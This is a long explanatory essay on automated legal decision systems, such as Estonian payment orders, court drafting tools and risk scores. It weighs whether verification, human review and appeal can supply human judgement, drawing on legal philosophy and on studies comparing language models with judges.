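# Can Verification, Appeal and Human Review Make Up for the Lack of Human Judgement in Automated Legal Systems?

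## What are automated legal systems, and what safeguards surround them?

An automated legal system is software that makes, drafts or recommends a decision on someone's legal rights or duties. Courts use them to order the payment of debts and to help write rulings (a court's written decisions). Public agencies use them to work out benefits and fines, and private bodies use them to settle disputes between people who have agreed to this. The oldest systems are simple calculation programs, while the newest run on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. These models generate text from patterns in a very large body of earlier text.

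Critics object that these systems lack judgement, the ability to decide a particular case well when the rules do not settle it or settle it badly. Defenders reply that the missing judgement can come from safeguards around the software: tests before launch, checks on past decisions, an official who approves the result, and a right of appeal. The strength of that reply depends on the safeguard and the system.

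### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems apply legal rules that programmers have written as explicit steps, and they produce a decision from the facts of a case. Many traffic fines and benefit calculations work this way. Nyman-Metcalf's *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* explains that Estonian agencies may automate a decision where the statute for their field allows it. Estonian courts also partly automate payment orders. A creditor claiming up to €8,000 applies online, and algorithms prepare the order from the information the parties supply. The creditor can enforce it like any ruling. Court staff keep a few tasks, such as settling which court has jurisdiction and ensuring the debtor receives the papers, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). The Institute also notes that the official description of the procedure does not expressly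 tell the parties that the first decision is semi-automated. Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* counts 31,120 payment-order matters that year, about a third fewer than in 2024, alongside 37,538 civil matters.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice planned to automate payment orders, a procedure with few and well-defined steps. A 2019 Wired article made Estonia famous for building a "robot judge", but no such project ever existed, according to the ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022).

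Some automated systems give judges a statistical score to consider when making a decision. The best known are criminal risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Developers base them on the records of past defendants, measuring which features, such as age and earlier arrests, were associated with later offences. The judge may follow the score or depart from it when deciding on bail or a sentence. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares court AI in Brazil, China and the United States, and traces the caution of American courts partly to early trouble with these scores. Brazil's rules for its judiciary forbid courts to predict reoffending from personality traits.

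Drafting tools produce text for a ruling that a judge then edits and signs. In August 2023 the Judicial Yuan, the branch of government that runs Taiwan's courts, announced one of the more ambitious of these tools. It would draft the whole ruling, including the verdict, facts, reasons, legal citations and a sentence based on earlier cases. A judge who was satisfied with the draft could enter it at once as the ruling, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The trial was to cover only drunk driving, at two district courts, but drunk driving accounted for 29,802 prosecutions in 2021, or 17.9 per cent of all criminal cases, according to Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*. Within a month the bar association and a judicial reform group were asking the Judicial Yuan to explain first how it would keep out errors and bias, according to a later report in the Taipei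 Times (2023). *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Judicial Yuan has since suspended the system.

Frankfurt's Frauke, another much-cited example, also did not reach regular use. It analysed the pleadings in air passengers' compensation claims, extracted data and suggested blocks of text for the ruling, according to a paper from the Landtag NRW, the parliament of a neighbouring state. By June 2025, according to the Hessian state government's *KI in Hessen*, the preliminary Frauke project was complete, officials were preparing a successor, and Hesse's courts had no AI in regular use.

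Other German courts have made more progress with more modest tools. Stuttgart's appeal court has an assistant called OLGA for the lawsuits that followed the diesel emissions scandal. It extracts the purchase price, mileage and similar facts from the files and inserts them into ruling templates that the judges have agreed on. Spoenle (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal*, stresses that a judge can open the passage each fact came from. At Königs Wusterhausen, the court responsible for Berlin's airport, judges have used a tool called Kai since February 2025 to find information in passenger claims faster. The court received 19,239 of these claims in 2025, 93 per cent of its civil caseload, according to the Berliner Abendblatt's *Erneut deutlich mehr Klagen von Fluggästen in Brandenburg* (2026).

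The largest deployment among these examples is in Shenzhen, in southern China, where 1,173 judges handle more than 700,000 cases a year, or roughly 600 each. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that they have used an AI system for everything from filing to drafting since 2023, and that the time needed to prepare a document has fallen from an hour to under five minutes. That figure doesn't include the time the judge spends reading the draft, which determines how much of a safeguard the judge's signature provides.

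Finally, some systems decide disputes because the parties have agreed to let them. An everyday example is the online marketplace, where buyers and sellers accept the platform's terms when they open their accounts. Software can then use tracking data and time limits to settle a complaint about a parcel that never arrived. Arbitration, in which the parties choose a private decision-maker instead of a court, is more formal, and the American Arbitration Association now offers an "AI Arbitrator" to parties who opt for it. Such systems may be sets of coded rules or language models. They form a separate category because their authority comes from consent and because courts reopen an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds.

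### Why institutions adopt them

Delay is the most pressing reason for automation. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that most people claiming disability benefits from the US Social Security Administration between 2008 and 2019 waited over a year for an appeal to be resolved, and that nearly 110,000 died before they had a final decision. Ferrari and colleagues link Brazil's lead in court AI to its litigation rate, which is among the highest in the world.

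Much of the work is also repetitive, which makes its cost look avoidable. EU law sets compensation for a cancelled or badly delayed flight at €250, €400 or €600 depending on distance, but German courts near large airports still received more than 121,000 such claims in 2025. Deutschlandfunk's *53.000 Klagen von Passagieren gegen Fluglinien im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports that the judges' association was still complaining in September 2026 that courts had no mature AI tool for these claims. In Stuttgart, appeal documents assembled from law firms' standard text could run past 180 pages. Of more than 28,000 diesel appeals filed there, fewer than 5,000 remained by autumn 2025. Spoenle attributes a good part of this drop to OLGA, though by then Germany's highest civil court had settled the main legal question and the scandal was fading.

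Automation can also make decisions more consistent. The Social Security Administration has about 1,500 administrative law judges, and Glaze and colleagues describe wide disparities between them, which a 1970s study had already attributed largely to subjective factors. The agency's appeals staff responded by mapping its policy onto a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. Software that follows such a tree treats like cases alike, but it also repeats the same mistake wherever a rule fits badly.

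These attractions are strongest for cases that look simple. Geoffrey Vos, the second most senior judge in England and Wales, suggested in November 2024 that AI could save time and money on largely mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension or the damages for an injury. He also called for a debate on whether this would breach human rights. Bug's *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, a critical article in a Croatian magazine, argues, however, that somebody first has to judge which cases are simple, and that a dispute that looks routine on paper can still have serious consequences for the person involved.

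Estonia's experience supports the critics here. The law obliges the court to check whether a consumer lender lent responsibly, even when a claim seems to involve only a contract, a sum and a missed date. But the payment-order procedure has no stage at which anyone examines evidence. Kalamees and Sein (2020) had already found that it often let creditors succeed with claims based on unfair contract terms. The software had not malfunctioned, but judges saw that the procedure was unsuited to consumer credit claims, and the courts eventually agreed to stop processing them this way for the time being. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, said that the courts had been "just creating more debtors", according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*.

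### Verification, human review and appeal

An example shows where each safeguard applies. Suppose a country pays an allowance to people who look after a disabled relative, provided they earn no more than €200 in any week. Dana cares for her disabled father and earns €150 a week. Her employer's payroll system breaks down for a month, and she then receives four weeks' wages, €600, on one day. Programmers at the benefits agency have coded "earn" as "receive", so the software counts the €600 as one week's earnings and refuses the allowance.

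Verification means checking that a system or a single output meets a stated standard, by testing, proof, source checking or audit. Before the launch, testers can try the system on made-up applications with known right answers. They will find Dana's problem only if someone thought to include late wages and decided what the right answer should be. Before the refusal goes out, a source check can compare the €600 with the employer's records, but the refusal passes because the two match.

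An audit checks a sample of past decisions, or the system's records, to estimate how often the system makes mistakes and what kind. Auditors might pull 500 refusals and find that 20 were based on late wages. The agency then knows about the fault and roughly how common it is, but this doesn't help Dana unless the agency reopens cases like hers.

Machines can also check people's work. Glaze and colleagues describe a tool that Social Security staff use to check draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem. The Korea Times reports that South Korea's courts plan similar checks on judges' draft rulings.

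Human review takes place when a decision is made, and it has a stronger and a weaker form. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. An officer who opens Dana's file may notice that she has never earned more than €150 in a week, and ask about the odd payment. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and steps in only on exceptions. This is much cheaper, but it depends on something marking the case as exceptional. Nothing marks Dana's, because her recorded income is three times the limit and her case looks like an easy refusal. Legal systems differ on how much human involvement they require, and for which decisions.

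An appeal is a fresh look at a decision by someone who can change it, and it happens only if the person affected asks for it. If Dana appeals and sends in her payslips, a tribunal that reads "earn" as referring to the weeks she worked can grant the allowance itself.

People often confuse appeal with judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public decision was lawful rather than whether it was the best one. Suppose the statute also lets the agency pay the allowance in cases of hardship. On appeal, a tribunal can decide for itself that Dana's case qualifies. On judicial review, a court asks whether the agency considered hardship at all, understood the statute, gave Dana a fair chance to respond, and reached a decision that a reasonable agency could reach. If the agency passes these tests, a harsh refusal can stand even if a tribunal would have overturned it on appeal. If the agency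 fails any of them, the court will usually cancel the refusal and send the case back, and the agency may then lawfully refuse again on better grounds.

American disability claims can go through both agency appeals and court review. A claimant who loses can ask the agency to reconsider, and then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who looks at the claim afresh and can take new evidence. The next appeal is to the agency's Appeals Council. Only after that can the claimant go to a federal court, which examines whether the agency followed the law and had enough evidence, and can send the case back. The vast majority of claims never reach court, so most people are protected only by the agency's internal appeals.

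### What a safeguard can supply

Governments disagree about which safeguard to rely on most. The German federal government's *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026) states that a person must always take the final decision and answer for it, and that human oversight should be the central means of detecting and correcting problems. In 2020, Villu Kõve, Chief Justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, was more willing to rely on appeal. He thought that AI might handle some standard matters from beginning to end where the law leaves no discretion, with people involved only if there was a dispute or an appeal. Latvia is planning payment orders that are made without a judge or any other person. A letter by Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025), in *EOPP and the Estonian Code of Civil Procedure*, shows that in October 2025 Latvia's justice ministry was still asking Estonian colleagues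 whether they knew of any faulty orders and how people appealed against them.

The German position gives one person two jobs, catching errors and answering for the result, but a person can do one without the other. An officer who signs 200 refusals a day answers for every one of them and may catch none of the errors in them. An audit catches errors, but no auditor answers to Dana for her refusal. She also needs reasons, because without them she cannot tell that the problem is the word "earn" and has little to argue with on appeal. Reasons do not ensure that a decision is right, however, since a language model can attach a fluent explanation to a wrong one. The questions for each safeguard are therefore whether it catches errors, supplies reasons and provides someone who answers for the result. A further question is whether a safeguard that does all three makes Dana's case any more likely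 to be decided well when the rule, as coded, decides it badly.

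## What is judgement, and why are machines said to lack it?

Dana lost her allowance because the people who wrote the €200 limit hadn't thought about wages that arrive a month late. An officer who noticed this and paid her anyway would be using judgement. So would a judge choosing between a fine and two years in prison, even though the rule in that case works as its makers intended. Some critics of automated legal systems instead want the decision to come from someone who believes the reasons given for it, or from someone who lives under the same law as the person affected. A machine could have only one of these four qualities, and a safeguard could supply only one, so each needs a separate explanation.

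### Four meanings of the word

The oldest account concerns rules that fit a case badly. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that lawmakers have to write in general terms, and that any general rule will produce bad results in some cases. His remedy, equity, is to decide as the lawmaker would have decided with the case in view. In an example from his *Rhetoric*, a law sets a penalty for wounding with iron without saying how large the piece of iron must be, and a man wearing an iron ring hits someone. He is guilty under the letter of the law, but an equitable judge sees that this is not the offence the lawmaker meant.

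The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why better drafting cannot remove the problem. General words have what he called an open texture, meaning that they apply clearly to a core of cases and doubtfully to others at the edge. If a council bans vehicles from a park, the ban covers a family car, but a child's electric toy car is a doubtful case. The council could not foresee everything people might bring to the park, so it never decided how much quiet it would give up for children's fun. When a child brings the toy car, somebody has to make that choice, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle it.

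Imprecise wording is only one source of such cases. Alston and Lehr, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), add that they also arise when technology or social change produces facts the lawmakers never had in mind, or when values conflict and there is no common scale for weighing them. They argue that a judge must then engage directly with values that society is still contesting, and that computation cannot do this work.

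Judges can exercise discretion and mercy where lawmakers have deliberately left a choice open. Suppose a theft statute allows anything from a fine to two years in prison, and a cleaner with no criminal record has taken €900 from an employer to pay for a brother's funeral. The judge exercises discretion in looking for the sentence that suits this theft, and shows mercy if, out of pity, he or she then imposes a lighter sentence than the cleaner deserves.

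A decision can also be defective even when its result is right, because of how the decision-maker reached it. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant who gave notice a week late. The judge dislikes the tenant's accent, finds for the landlord because of it, and writes a ruling about late notice. The law supports the result and the ruling is well argued. The tenant still has a serious complaint, because the judge did not decide the case for the reasons in the ruling. Judgement in this sense means deciding for reasons one actually holds.

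Finally, people sometimes use "judgement" to mean a decision made by someone whom others can judge in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour of drunk driving could later face the same charge, and a judge who takes a bribe can go to prison. Both facts affect what a verdict means to the defendant, who receives it from an equal, though neither makes a particular verdict more accurate.

### The case against machine judges

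In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued against letting computers act as judges. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He accepted that a computer could produce judicial decisions, and that some might be correct, but objected that it would reach them on a basis no human being should accept, because human concerns would always be alien to it. He concluded that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise. This is a claim about what people ought to do, so a more capable computer does not refute it. But Weizenbaum left it rather unclear what is wrong with the basis of a decision that happens to be correct.

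The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave a fuller answer in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do well "reckoning", meaning calculation with representations such as numbers and labels. He argued that judgement also requires a commitment to the world those representations stand for, and responsibility for getting that world right. In Dana's case, the benefits software works only with the €600 in the income field. An officer with judgement would treat that figure as evidence of what Dana did at work that week, and would look for another explanation if it made no sense. Smith was criticising the AI of his time and the methods behind it, and did not claim that a machine with judgement was impossible.

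In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) disputes the futurist view of legal practice as an algorithm that turns facts into outputs. He accepts that automation can work where both the law and the facts are clear, as in tax software. But he argues that due process and appeals depend on a responsible person explaining the decision in ordinary language to the person affected. On this view, a program that prints the same words does not meet the requirement, because no person is responsible for them.

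Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), expected arguments from machine error to weaken as the technology improved, so they looked for one that would still hold. They argued that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. A juror who knows this bears in mind that she could have been the defendant. They add that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. The argument fits juries best, since a salaried judge is unlikely ever to claim a carer's allowance, though the same limit would apply to her if she did.

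A related argument, from the preprint *What is it like to be a Judge*, is that a human judge remains the same accountable person over time, with a conscience formed by decades of experience, whereas a developer may retrain or replace a model before the appeal is heard. A court could solve the practical part of this problem by requiring the developer to keep the old version and run it again, so that the appeal judges could examine how it behaves. However, the stored copy would still not be accountable to anyone.

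*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) summarises a newspaper article in which Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, draws on several of these ideas. He argues that AI cannot empathise with people and their failings, and that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter alongside logic. He also predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine. He still sees a place for AI in the courts, and thinks it can be invaluable for navigating the documents in a complex fraud case. Surveys can test the prediction about acceptance. The point about empathy is harder to settle, because it is unclear whether a judge has to feel for the defendant or only has to decide as a person with such feelings would.

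### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 draft, the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that only the decision matters. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, for example, ten average judges write rulings in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the rulings without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human competitor. It need not match the best judges, because a court cannot fill its bench with them. The standard is higher for a seat on the Supreme Court, because the human competitors would be experienced appellate judges.

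Each panel member reports whether the ruling was persuasive, not whether it was correct, because lawyers disagree about whether hard legal questions have a single correct answer. For Volokh, a reader who admires the craft of an argument but still thinks the other side should have won has not been persuaded.

The program uses the same measure, persuasiveness to the panel, to choose its ruling. It writes the most persuasive ruling it can for each result open to the court, then issues the one that scores highest. In a dispute over the toy car, it would draft the best ruling that the toy is a vehicle and the best ruling that it is not, and issue the more persuasive one. Volokh argues that anyone who can build a program to write persuasive briefs for lawyers has therefore done nearly all the work of building a judge.

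He then describes how a program could be promoted from drafting rulings for a human judge to deciding cases alone. The court would promote it if judges almost never had to revise its drafts and it also passed the blind contest, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking each piece of work. Companies could try the idea first in arbitration. Fact-finding needs a different contest, in which the program and several judges watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know the truth.

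Volokh replies to most of the objections above. Some philosophers hold that a machine cannot follow rules because it has no commitment to them. In response, Volokh imagines two machine judges. Programmers have given Judge Hal the rules of law and instructions for applying them, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible rulings and screens them against precedent. If the panel finds Robby's rulings more faithful to the law, he argues, Robby is the better judge, regardless of its internal workings. The panel can also rate rulings for compassion, by whatever standard its members hold. If the program scores higher than human judges, defendants will get more compassionate decisions from it, even if a machine cannot be compassionate.

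He concedes more on reasons. He would require the program only to provide reasons that support its result, not to explain why it reached that result. But he adds that human judges often cannot say why they believed a witness either. They react first and then offer an explanation they hope will persuade.

The contest can measure how well a program fits rules to awkward cases, as long as the organisers include some. This is a limitation because the organisers can only include cases that somebody has thought of, and Aristotle and Hart were concerned with unforeseen ones. A program might win on ten ordinary disputes and then mishandle the first case about an electric toy car. A newly promoted human judge might make the same mistake, but the next judge may see the problem, while every copy of the program will repeat it.

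The contest also tests discretion, and it tests mercy insofar as mercy is a matter of results, since experienced judges can tell a merciful sentence from a harsh one. It does not show that the program decided for the reasons it gave, which Volokh thinks we can do without, or make the program someone whom others can judge in turn. Volokh regards a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility as means to fair and sound results, so in his view a machine with better results would not need them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would reply that equality between judge and judged is valuable even when it does not improve results, and no contest between rulings can settle that disagreement.

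The closest thing to a test comes from legal education. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which sixteen professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers blind. They preferred the AI answer in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons with a professor's answer. This is strong evidence that models can explain law persuasively to experts. But explaining contract law to students is easier than deciding a dispute in which both sides have a case. The professors were also choosing the better of two answers, which is less than Volokh requires.

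Judges have also begun to ask models interpretive questions. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions a federal appellate judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet fit for this use. They found the results of earlier experiments brittle, and they say a persuasive answer does not show that the model has correctly identified what a contract or statute means. Their objection exposes a weakness in the blind contest, because a panel that reads one polished ruling cannot tell whether a slightly different wording of the question would have reversed the model's answer.

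### Must the reasons be the machine's own?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, accepts everything Volokh claims about the quality of machine rulings but still rejects machine judges. The argument rests on a thought experiment about a creature called the syntax monster, which knows every statistical regularity in every existing text. Given the documents in a case, it can predict, word for word, the ruling a human judge would have written. A society therefore makes the monster a judge, and the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

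Tom asks why. The monster's honest answer is that it predicted this ruling from patterns of characters in earlier texts. That explains the text but gives Tom no reason to pay. The ruling does contain legal reasons, and they may be good ones, but they are part of the predicted text and played no role in deciding against him. Nobody would object if an economist relied on correlations, because a market forecast has to be accurate but does not have to justify anything to anyone.

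Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI that works from correlations is in the monster's position, however accurate it becomes. The argument does not depend on machines being unconscious, unable to understand language, opaque or prone to mistakes.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the origin of a decision matters even when the reasons attached to it are sound, which someone on Volokh's side may question. In many disputes the law would support more than one result, so the court's choice is right partly because it came out of a defensible process, one that decides cases by reasons. A decision reached by correlation lacks this justification, and adding a persuasive text afterwards does not change how it was reached.

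The argument is weakest in its comparison with people, because a human judge's thinking also depends on the activity of nerve cells, which is not legal reasoning. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the comparison confuses two levels. Nerve cells correspond to the current in a computer's circuits, whereas statistical processing corresponds to thought, and philosophers widely agree that thought is not reducible to nerve cells in the way that an algorithm is reducible to its circuits. But that difference is what is in dispute. If a judge whose thinking depends on nerve cells can still decide a case because of a legal argument, a critic has to show why a model that learned from correlations never could. How far a model's written reasons determine its answers is partly an empirical question.

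The argument may also have broader implications than most critics want. Ebrahimi Afrouzi extends it to payment orders that a judge copies from software, which would make even a plainly correct order defective. Yet a program that follows coded rules is not much like the syntax monster, because its output can include the legal reason for the order, namely the rule that produced it. For instance, the rule might be that the creditor filed a complete claim and the debtor did not object in time.

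### Judges and models on the same cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges in an experiment published in 2016. The appeal is based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It has four versions, because the materials portray the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agrees with precedent or goes against it. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o whether it would affirm or reverse the decision in each version.

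Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way in the earlier research. The portrayal of the defendant had influenced the professional judges, however, and precedent had affected them less. The size of these effects among judges is uncertain because only 31 took part, about eight for each of the four versions.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary written by the chatbot Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, describes the two men's attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

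Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 and a more everyday question. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a claim arising from a car accident. There were eight versions of the case. Half placed the judge in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. The other half placed the judge in South Dakota, which has a looser standard under which the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute applies. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties live. The versions also varied in whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska and in which party was more sympathetic.

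The judges followed the law in 52 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 100 per cent. *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, also gives the scores of the other models that Posner and Saran tested.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
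| US federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

A judge can get about half the cases right without guessing. One who always applied the law of the state where the accident happened would score 100 per cent in Wyoming and zero in South Dakota, an average of 50. The "correct" answer for South Dakota depends on the assumption about where the parties live, and a judge who reads the standard as allowing more discretion has not necessarily made a mistake. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, Klerman and Spamann also acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of having a rule or a standard from the effect of a judge's liking for what it requires. The same account reports that sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges this time, or on GPT-5.

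In later studies covering more models, the models look less like strict formalists. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in controversial criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional statements could hurt defendants, because the simulated jurors sometimes took them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. The political outlook Wu assigned to a juror also strongly affected the severity of the verdict. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that a person's prestige swayed models less than it sways people, but that models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to credit victims with better character because someone has wronged them. So models can disregard sympathy when deciding a point of law and still respond to it when assessing a person.

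*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) bears directly on Hart's problem of open texture. It compares 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about whether some conduct was reasonable, a term the law uses for situations that no list of rules could cover. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones, which counts against the claim that machines cannot apply a vague standard at all. However, their answers were more uniform, and occasionally a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour the government and corporations more than people did, and the government is the opposing party in a benefits case like Dana's.

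When models give the same answer, that does not show that the law requires it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which looks at how models fill gaps in contracts, found far less disagreement among models than among people. Models differed widely, however, on whether to advise breaking a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can get full compensation. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions on this question. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases. Lawyers have argued about the question for decades. A court that used one of these models would settle it for every litigant, probably without noticing that it had taken a position on a disputed question.

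### Do judges err, or do they rightly depart from the rules?

According to a Washington Post article excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the war crimes result shows either how fallible judges are or how wise they are, and these may be the same thing. On the less flattering reading, the judges made mistakes. Whether a lower court followed precedent does not depend on whether the defendant is likeable, and a defendant with a less appealing life story deserves the same law. Volokh lists the pull of sympathetic but legally irrelevant stories among the human prejudices that a machine judge could avoid. The accident case also supports this reading, because it is hard to see what injustice a judge would prevent by applying the wrong state's law, and the judges' departures from the law did not measurably favour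 the more sympathetic party.

Posner and Saran defend the judges and see their apparent weakness as a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They also argue that GPT-4o is probably the worse judge, since it decided like a law student and most people would rather have an experienced judge decide their case. They suggest that it decided this way because models learn from published rulings and textbooks, which present judges as people who simply follow the law. Judges do not always write down what moved them. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner calls this the "paradox of the official story". If he is right, Volokh's test has a problem too, since a program trained on rulings would learn how judges justify their decisions rather than how they make them.

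The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds. Judges are surely better than students at many things, such as running a trial or seeing through a witness, but that does not show they are better at deciding when to depart from a rule. Experience can also make people careless about precedent. To show that judges depart from rules wisely, an experiment would have to vary how unjust the rule's result is and check whether judges depart more often when it is worse. The war crimes study instead varied how likeable the defendant was. In the accident study, judges departed somewhat more often from South Dakota's flexible standard than from Wyoming's rule, as one would expect if they were using discretion, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 also scored about half, so that score alone is not evidence of wisdom.

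The experiments show that some models apply a stated rule more reliably than federal judges do. Neither study included a rule that fitted the facts badly, so they don't show how GPT-5 would have dealt with Aristotle's ring or Dana's late wages.

### What could come from outside the machine?

In his lecture, Posner considered cases so close that they could go either way. The University of Chicago Law School reports that he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". He wants someone to argue with, not greater accuracy, since a human's coin flip is no more accurate than a machine's. An institution can arrange this without changing the software, by naming an official who answers for the decision. Of everything people mean by judgement, this accountability is the easiest to add from outside, but also the easiest to add in name only, because an official who passes on the machine's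 result has to answer for reasons that someone or something else supplied.

Fitting the rule to an unforeseen case is harder to add, because someone first has to notice that the case is unusual. Tests and audits cannot be relied on to correct Dana's own refusal. A person has to look at her file, either when the decision is made or on appeal, and have the facts, time and authority to depart from the software's calculation. Discretion and mercy depend on the same things, above all on authority. Even a humane reviewer cannot show mercy if their only task is to confirm that the €600 matches the employer's records.

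Someone outside the machine can supply reasons they actually hold only by thinking the case through. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a judge who reconsiders the whole case might make up for the machine's missing reasons, but would also make its decision redundant. In this view, limiting full review to appeals would not help, because everyone who loses before a machine has the same ground for appeal. Tired or overworked reviewers may also adopt the text they are given without thinking the case through.

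The dilemma is real for a machine that decides cases, but much less so for one that prepares them. Stuttgart's OLGA finds the mileage and the purchase price in the file, and a judge who relies on it for those can still make the whole decision. Smith, Howard and Edezhath propose a way to identify the points in a court's workflow where a model could help without violating due process (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging*, 2026). The difficulty is greatest for tools that recommend an answer before a person decides. How far the dilemma applies to these tools depends on whether the person still forms their own view after seeing the recommendation, which researchers can measure.

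## Do judges correct the errors in a machine's recommendation?

Researchers have studied this question most closely for criminal risk scores. Judges are free to reject a score, and a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime usually proves right or wrong within a year or two. Few legal decisions allow such a clear check. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research, most of it American, and conclude that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

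A modest effect could mean that judges sensibly ignored bad advice or that they wasted good advice. To find out which, researchers have to make two comparisons. If judges with the score do better than the score alone, human review is working as a safeguard. If they do better than judges without the score, the software is helping. A court can get one of these benefits without the other.

### What the machine and the judge can see

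Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the machine and the judge as two ways of predicting the same outcome, such as a new arrest. The machine's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and earlier convictions. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for facts about the case that are not in the database, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. The term ε is noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner, which can affect the judge but does little to predict the risk.

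The judge can observe U, which is not available to the machine, but weighs the evidence less consistently than the machine weighs the recorded facts. Together they could therefore decide better than either would alone, provided the judge departs from the score because of U and not because of ε. This is hard because the two can feel alike to the judge. For example, a defendant who avoids the judge's eye may be planning to flee, or may never have been in a courtroom before.

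The scores leave errors for judges to correct. Most of the tools add up points for a handful of factors, using weights from older statistical methods, and are not AI in the current sense. One common measure of their quality is how often a defendant who went on to offend received a higher score than one who did not. Random scoring would achieve 50 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the figure ranged from 64 to 73 per cent. Even these figures depend on police and court records, which miss many crimes.

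### How well do judges predict without a score?

Researchers can check a judge's predictions against what defendants did afterwards only for those the judge released, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They call this the selective labels problem. They can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something the record does not show. Sentencing adds another difficulty, since a judge may send someone to prison as a punishment rather than because of a prediction.

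Jon Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this in a 2018 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. They looked at bail decisions in which judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The courts had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were stricter than others. Strict judges jailed some people whom lenient judges would have released, so the researchers used the defendants whom lenient judges released to infer how those people would probably have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

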